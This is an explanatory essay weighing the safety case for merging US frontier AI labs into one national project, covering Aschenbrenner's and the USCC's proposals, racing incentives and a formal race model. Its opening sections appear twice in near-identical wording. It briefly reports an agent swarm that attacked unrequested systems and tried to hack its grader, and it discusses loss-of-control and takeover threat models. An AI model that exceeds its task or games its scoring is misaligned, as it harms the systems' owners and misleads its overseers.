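# The safety case for putting AGI development under one national project

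## What is a single national AGI project, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A single national AGI project is an effort, led or directed by a government, that includes all of a country's frontier AI development. The United States does not have one, and its most capable AI models are built by private companies that compete for customers, staff and investors. Supporters of a national project want the government to end that competition by bringing the companies' most advanced work into one organization. The idea reached a wide audience in 2024 through an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan advisory body.

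The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why many researchers expect superintelligence to come soon after AGI. A machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would outdo people at many tasks from the start. It could also do AI research, and each generation of systems could then help to build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes this process is already starting across the industry.

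An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Copying the file takes a tiny fraction of the enormous computing power needed to train a leading model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a 2026 incident that pointed towards this, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within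 six to twelve months. Researchers disagree about how bad such failures could get. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. The *International AI Safety Report* records disagreement among its own experts about how severe the risks may become.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On October 27, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its capability index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies held the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50. The top model classed as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download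 its weights, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 46, though Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The order was different on Arena, a website where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google had the top three models there, Meta was fourth, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. The highest Chinese model was 22nd, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the technology site IT之家. Both rankings have several American companies close together at the top.

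### Why no company slows down alone

Suppose two companies each believe their next model needs six more months of safety work. Each would wait if the other did. But a company that waits alone loses customers and investors to its rival, and the public still gets a model released without the extra work. So both release their models sooner than they would like.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On September 12, Amodei went further and called for a slower pace of development. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google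 DeepMind all agreed within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

The challenge was fair, because a company gives up very little by endorsing restraint in public. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. If every company would rather go slowly together than race, they mostly need a way to check on one another. Amodei's proposal that every lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees would help. But if a company would rather continue while its rivals wait, promises will not stop it, and somebody with power over all the companies has to enforce the pause.

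## What is a single national AGI project, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A single national AGI project is an effort, led or directed by a government, that carries out all of a country's frontier AI development. The United States does not have one. Private companies build the most capable American AI models and compete for customers, staff and investors. Supporters of a national project want the government to end that competition by bringing the companies' most advanced work into one organization. The idea reached a wide audience in 2024 through an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan advisory body.

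The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gives two reasons why superintelligence might come soon after AGI. A machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would outdo people at many tasks from the start. It could also do AI research, and each generation of systems could then help to build a better one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, is starting to happen across the industry.

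An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying the file takes very little. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Amodei described a 2026 incident that showed signs of this, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Barnett and Scher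 (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* disagree about how severe the risks may become.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On October 27, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its capability index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies held the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50. The best model in the open-weight class (models whose weights anyone may download) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46, though its maker, Moonshot, had yet to release the weights. The order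 was different on Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google had the top three models there, Meta was fourth, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. The highest Chinese model was 22nd, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Both lists have several American companies close together at the top.

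### Why no company slows down alone

Suppose two companies both believe that their next models need six more months of safety work. Each would take the six months if the other did. But a company that waits alone loses customers and investors to its rival, and the public gets the rival's rushed model anyway. So both companies release their models sooner than they would like.

Many people inside the labs say they are in this position. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On September 12, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours,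 Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all said they agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

The challenge was fair, because a company gives up very little by endorsing restraint in public. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. If every company would rather go slowly together than race, they mostly need a way to check on one another. Amodei's proposal that every lab admit outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, would help with that. But if a company would prefer to press on while its rivals wait, promises will not hold it back, and somebody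 with power over all the companies has to enforce the pause.

A national project would go further and remove the domestic rivals altogether, which could leave more time for safety work. A company one month ahead of its nearest competitor can spend at most a month on extra caution before it loses first place. If the American labs merged, their nearest competitor would probably be in China. The project could then choose to spend the whole American lead on safety, but it could not safely spend more. Amodei accepts the same limit for a slowdown among separate companies, saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the companies slow by more than their lead.

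Supporters also argue that companies cannot protect their model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that stopping theft by a motivated state may be impossible without government help. Supporters further object that the executives who now decide how fast to develop AI and what to release answer to investors rather than voters.

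### How far a government could go

Nationalization, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, is the far end of a range, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes clear. Here are the main roles a government could take, from the least control to the most, with an example of each:

- Regulation. From 2023 until January 2025, a presidential order required companies to notify the government of plans to train models above a set amount of computing, and to disclose the results of safety tests.
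- Defense contracting. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified government work, then clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.
- A minority shareholding. The US government owns part of the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump said it might take stakes in leading AI companies, as Tech Times reported in *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).
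- A joint venture. No frontier lab has entered one of this kind, but in 1987 American chipmakers formed Sematech, a research consortium that they and the Defense Department paid for together.
- A forced merger. Britain's Railways Act of 1921 compelled some 120 railway companies to combine into four, which stayed in private hands.
- Full state ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into national labs under democratic control.

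The order is only rough, since a defense ministry that buys much of a lab's output may have more say over the lab than a shareholder with a few percent of the stock. Many writers use the term soft nationalization for the middle of the range, where a government controls a company through contracts, orders, security rules or shareholdings without owning it outright. According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. To own a company outright, the government could take all of its shares and pay the holders the "just compensation" that the Constitution requires, as *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains.

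### Merging and owning are separate choices

A government that wants to reorganize AI development has to decide who should own the labs and how many there should be, and any combination of the two is possible.

| | Several competing developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | The American AI industry today | A private consortium under government direction |
| State owner | Several state labs, each with its own leadership | One fully state-owned project |

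State ownership does not by itself end competition. The US government owns both of its nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, yet they competed over bomb designs for much of the Cold War. A merger also does not require state ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing industry for national defense, to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, but the companies would still belong to their shareholders. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice.

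The concern about racing is a reason to merge labs, not just to nationalize them, because two state labs with rival directors and separate budgets might race much as two companies do. Protecting model weights doesn't require a merger, since a government could impose strict security on separate private labs. Regulation might even address racing itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines a law that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anyone who favors a single project on safety grounds has to show that it would be safer than rules like these, which would bind every lab and keep them all in business.

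### Safety, China and money

People also want state control of AI for reasons that have little to do with safety, and public debate mixes these with the safety case. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, who opposes state control, lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing together as the usual grounds for it. Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Taken alone, his remark could rest on any of the grounds Thierer lists.

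One of the other motives is to beat China. The USCC wanted a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, and Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, as Open Magazine reported in *AI's Brake War* (2026). A government with this aim might merge the labs to pool their chips and researchers and develop AGI faster. Another motive is to share AI's profits. In June 2026 Tech Times described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, an idea that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to take further. Sharing profits doesn't require merging the labs, and it may even work against caution, since a government that holds shares in the labs gains when they grow quickly.

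Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with today's light regulation and rate the risk of loss of control as "high" for both. They expect the project to lower the risk of misuse from high to low, but to raise the risks of war and of lasting bad government from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgments, and they apply to a project in which the US government races for unilateral control over AI worldwide. A project designed for caution might rate better on loss of control, if a government would really build one.

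### The Manhattan Project

Both supporters and critics compare the proposal to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it through the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Corps of Engineers set up in August 1942 and General Leslie Groves took command of in September. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the weapons. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Its scientists tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan that August. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947.

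Levin and Maas estimate that the Manhattan Project lasted about three and a half years and that its spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. In the American economy of 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year, and they thought an effort on that scale was effectively beyond the private sector. Private plans have since reached that scale. OpenAI's Stargate data-center project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years, according to Bengio and colleagues, or $125 billion a year on average. Money is therefore a weaker reason for a government project than it was in 1942. A government could still add the authority to decide who works on what, and when to stop.

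The wartime project also relied heavily on private firms. According to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, they were integral to enriching uranium, while the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford and remained a private company throughout. An AGI project would not need a remote site like Los Alamos. Levin and Maas point out that computing work can go on in many places at once, and that a government could support private developers in secret.

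The Manhattan Project differs most from the proposed AGI project in its purpose. The US government began it because it feared Germany would build a bomb first, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Groves's job was to finish quickly, whereas people who want a national AGI project for safety reasons want one that can wait.

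## What did the 2024 proposals say?

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as a pursuit of what people now call AGI. In their 2020 paper, whose subtitle asks how we could tell when AGI is "a 'Manhattan Project' away", they attribute the initiative's failure to bad timing, because money speeds up work on a technical problem only after scientists have divided it into parts that many teams can work on at once. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which parts to pay for. By 1942 physicists did know. Levin and Maas call the period that begins at such a point a "runway", and they thought AI had probably not reached its runway in 2020. They warned that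 once it did, each government would fear that its rivals were about to sprint for AGI, and the rush could compromise safety.

People in Silicon Valley discussed a national project for years before the public heard of it, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024, and the USCC's recommendation followed that November. The two proposals ask for different things, and only Aschenbrenner makes a safety case.

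### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company saw this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. On June 4 he released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it. He therefore stood to gain if investors shared his view that AGI was close. He called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that this date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

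Aschenbrenner makes the case for a national project in the essay *IV. The Project*. He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government to do too little about AI for years and then a great deal at once, as it did more quickly with Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

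He expects AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028. At some point, an alarming event occurs. An AI system might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems by itself, or officials might discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is near, and around 2026 or 2027 people in Washington start asking whether they need a Manhattan Project. A few hundred researchers then move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster goes up at record speed. He expects AI systems to be rapidly improving AI by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

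Aschenbrenner does not expect the government to be quick or skillful. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored the finding for months. The full effort began that December. Aschenbrenner takes this history to show that an enormous project can follow a feeble start. But the United States entered the Second World War that month, and Covid was filling hospitals by late March 2020, so voters and officials could see both emergencies. AGI might arrive without such a clear signal, and Aschenbrenner admits that a lot depends on which warnings come and when.

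### What the merged project would look like

Aschenbrenner says the project need not be "literal nationalization", though it might be. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The government, the leading labs and the big cloud computing companies might set up a joint venture through defense contracts, which would in practice make the work a project of the national security state. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the "voluntary" safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

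The Boeing comparison shows how a government can direct private firms without owning them, but it doesn't support the plan to combine them. Boeing and Lockheed Martin depend on the Pentagon, but they are separate companies that bid against each other. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his version would give private companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

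Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars, and Aschenbrenner also wants it involved as a check on the project. In a footnote, he points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. He otherwise leaves the chain of command open and complains that hardly anybody has worked on it.

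He also proposes two kinds of agreement with other countries. Close allies would join the project itself, under an agreement modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. He names Britain, where DeepMind is based; Japan and South Korea, which matter to the supply of chips; and the NATO countries. A wider group, including some non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. He models this second agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

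Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell civilian products again once the dangerous period has passed, with military uses reserved for the government. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used what it had learned in the 707 airliner, and he expects superintelligence to follow the same path. He gives no test for deciding that the danger is over, so the return to private development would depend on the judgment of the people running the project.

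### Five reasons for a government project

Aschenbrenner gives five reasons why private companies should not build superintelligence on their own:

- National defense. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The military would need it first for protection against superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and drone swarms able to destroy nuclear forces in a surprise attack.
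- Chain of command. A chief executive whose staff consisted mostly of AI systems could overthrow the government without needing any employee's help. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for a long time, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".
- Security. A company probably cannot protect its model weights once stealing them becomes the top priority of China's intelligence service. The government could vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure facilities and physically defend the data centers.
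- Safety. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that billions of superintelligent agents stay under control, and competition could push every lab to rush ahead anyway. The United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving the problem, which separate labs could do only by coordinating (the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson later disputed that merging them was the answer).
- International stability. The United States would need a clear lead over authoritarian governments to get through the first years of superintelligence safely. It would then have to keep hostile states and terrorists from building weapons with superintelligence of their own, and shut down any system that escaped another country's control.

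In discussing safety, Aschenbrenner considers regulation as an alternative to a national project. He thinks it might work if AI developed slowly, but not during an "intelligence explosion", his term for very fast recursive self-improvement. He argues that safety standards take years to write, while the people in charge would have to make life-or-death decisions every week from ambiguous data. In his example, tests hint that the next system may be dangerous, and the leaders are considering whether to delay training by three months when intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

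Aschenbrenner does not say what the leaders should do. His example poses a problem for his own case, because the leaders of a single project have the authority to wait but may still be afraid to use it. The safety reason therefore depends on the security reason. If spies can copy the weights, the project has no lead that would let it slow down, and Aschenbrenner says that after a theft the labs' precautions "won't even matter". Merging the labs would do little to make development more cautious unless it also stopped espionage.

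The job Aschenbrenner describes also creates a conflict between speed and caution. Whoever runs the project has "to build AGI, and to build it fast", while fighting off spies and preventing a rogue superintelligence. A leader judged on building AGI quickly will be reluctant to give up months to prevent a rogue superintelligence. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would handle such choices competently, but he thinks leaving them to startups would be worse. That claim needs evidence about both governments and startups.

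### Where the prediction becomes advocacy

Early in the essay, Aschenbrenner writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is forecasting a government project whether or not one is desirable. Near the end he repeats the point and adds that the project is inevitable, though it might turn out badly.

Much of the chapter on the project in *Situational Awareness* is a recommendation. One heading calls the project "the only way", and the chapter repeats that "we will need the government" for security, for safety and for winning the race. It describes the project as the only sane option and says that if it is coming anyway, "earlier seems better". The last lines present joining the project as a future duty.

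Evidence that frightened officials will take over AI development does not show that they should. The claim that a national project is inevitable also makes work on licensing rules or treaties seem pointless without addressing the merits of either, and Aschenbrenner calls nearly all other AI governance work a "sideshow". But what the government does depends partly on what people urge it to do. Within three weeks of the series' publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had summarized it for a general readership, including the prediction that superintelligence would be the country's most important defense project. Five months later, a body created by Congress asked for something that sounded similar.

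### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. On November 19, 2024, the commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members had approved. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

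The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a typical scientist at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the program had succeeded.

The first of the recommendation's two specific actions was for Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Government agencies usually depend on funds that Congress approves a year at a time, but a data center takes years to plan and build. A company that can count on several years of payments is more likely to start building one.

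Under the proposal, Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government operates under the Defense Production Act. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders on time must fill those rated DX first, then those rated DO, and ordinary commercial orders last. Suppose a manufacturer of electrical transformers has orders from a hospital, an army base and an AI data center. If only the data center's order were rated DX, the manufacturer would have to fill it first, even if the others had been waiting longer.

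The recommendation would give contracts to several companies without merging them. The companies would keep their owners and could go on competing. In February 2025 Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. The Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

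The recommendation contains no safety reason either, and no provision for testing AI systems, protecting model weights or slowing down if something goes wrong. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government. An AI system that its developers cannot control is dangerous whichever country built it, even if there may be good reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one. When asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation, Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he expected the Trump administration to accept some, and that he would worry more if the United States grew complacent while China surged ahead.

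A program like this could even make commercial racing worse, because it would give several competing labs more money, get them equipment faster, and reward them for progress towards AGI. The Commission's version offers very little to someone who wants a national project to reduce the pressure on companies to rush.

### The evidence that China was racing

The recommendation assumed that the United States had a rival in developing AGI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He also suggested faster permits for data centers as one way for the government to help companies develop AI.

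Critics pointed out on the day of publication that the Commission had given almost no evidence for Helberg's claim. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. The Commission did find the United States and China "neck and neck" across important technologies, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* noted. But a country can compete hard in chips, robots and commercial AI without trying to build AGI. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which people often cite as proof of a race, reads like industrial policy, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry and a call for laws and ethical rules.

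The critics also found basic mistakes in the report, which referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a model. These errors suggest that nobody with technical knowledge closely checked the report's top recommendation, though they are little evidence of China's intentions.

Kuiken came closest to replying in an interview with Axios, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American observers with a strong model. He said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. In his view, the United States should not wait for its intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought.

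This argument for acting without evidence has some merit. Intelligence agencies do miss things, and if AGI brought a decisive military advantage, learning of a Chinese project too late could be disastrous. DeepSeek's success also showed that American observers could underestimate Chinese developers. But the same argument could be made whether or not China is racing, since any lack of evidence could be explained by saying that the agencies had yet to find it. The argument also leaves out the harm that could follow from being wrong, which could include starting the race that the Commission feared.

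Later testimony supported the critics. In April 2026 Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but were pursuing a broad effort that ran from chips to applications. His statement was about the government's aims and did not settle what individual Chinese companies are trying to build. Four months later, nearly two years after the Commission had called for a race, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official report on China's strength in AI.

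### What happened to the recommendation

Congress did not create the program. In early 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers, who were mostly busy with a large budget bill. The Commission has since shifted its focus to other topics.

The *2025 Report to Congress* had chapters on manufacturing, space, energy and supply chains, but none on AGI. Its introduction mentioned AI alongside quantum computing as a technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the Commission asked for another sweeping technology initiative that year, mainly for quantum technology, though it also named AI.

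In March 2026 a Commission research paper, *Two Loops*, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but described a different kind of competition. Chinese companies release open models that are cheap to run. Factories that use them produce data about physical work, which helps build better industrial AI. Because this cycle needs less computing power than training a frontier model, American limits on advanced chips may not stop it. If the paper is right, a country could reach AGI first and still fall behind in manufacturing and robotics, and a crash program aimed only at AGI would not address that problem.

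Kuiken's emphasis changed too. In August 2026 he told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a summary in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026) from 观察者网, a Chinese news site hostile to the Commission. By November he was vice chair and Schriver was chair. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, had one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission's main proposals on AI were that Chinese open-weight models undergo independent security checks before anyone used them in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings, and that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity needed at home. These proposals did not include a national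 AGI program.

Members of Congress have been working on similar problems. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models, which American businesses already use widely. The committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, and penalizing Chinese developers that illicitly extract capabilities from American models. These measures would regulate or support an industry of many companies and don't require a single lab.

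### The two proposals side by side

| | Aschenbrenner's essay, June 2024 | USCC recommendation, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build superintelligence before authoritarian rivals, with enough of a lead to control it | Reach AGI first |
| Form | The leading labs merge into one project, through defense contracts or a joint venture | The government signs multiyear contracts with several companies and gives AI supplies top priority |
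| Safety reasoning | A single project could spend its lead on caution, and competing labs would struggle to | None |
| Oversight | Congress provides the money, the Senate confirms key officials, and allies act as a further check | Congress provides the money, and the executive branch settles the details |

Neither proposal names an official who could stop a training run or sets a test that an AI system must pass before the work continues, and these are the omissions that matter most for safety. The Commission wanted speed, so it had no use for such rules. Aschenbrenner needed them, because his safety reason for a merged project is that it could choose to wait. He explains why competing companies might be unable to wait, but he does not require the project's leaders to do so.

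## Would one project end commercial racing?

People who want to merge the labs for safety reasons rely on a short argument:

1. Competition makes frontier labs take less care than they would if they had no competitors.
2. A merger would remove each American lab's domestic competitors.
3. A merged project would therefore take more care.

Even without commercial racing, a merged project would be careful only if the people running it wanted to be careful and nothing else was hurrying them. A government would also want to know whether rules for separate labs could achieve the same result with less disruption.

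The evidence that competition makes people careless is fairly good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants raced an opponent for at least five rounds and chose between safe and unsafe development. A taste for risk did not by itself explain the unsafe choices, since players also stuck to early habits, reacted to their opponents' choices, and feared falling behind. However, an unsafe choice in the game raised only that player's own risk of a setback, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

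In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company added that it would not do this lightly, but such a policy still lets a lab's least careful rival influence its standards.

### A model of the race

The best-known formal support for a merger comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. The model has five variables:

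- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping, because differences in skill mostly decide the race.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

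The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

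### Two teams and five teams

Suppose that µ and e are both 1 and that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Two teams have the same safety level s. If one of them lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning rather than losing is worth s to the team, so the cut adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 1% chance of causing a disaster, which subtracts 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. The team gains overall as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams therefore end up at 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

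With five teams, the same cut still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning, so the gain is 0.01 × s. The loss falls to 0.01 × 1/5, or 0.002, because the team expects to win only one time in five. All five teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.2, where the risk of disaster is 80%. Each team in a crowded race worries less about its own carelessness because another team will probably build the AI.

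The general formula for this case is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Lower enmity (e) makes the race safer. If e is 0.5 and µ is still 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams run a 60% risk.

The results also depend on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the team in second place. These formulas give the following risks of disaster:

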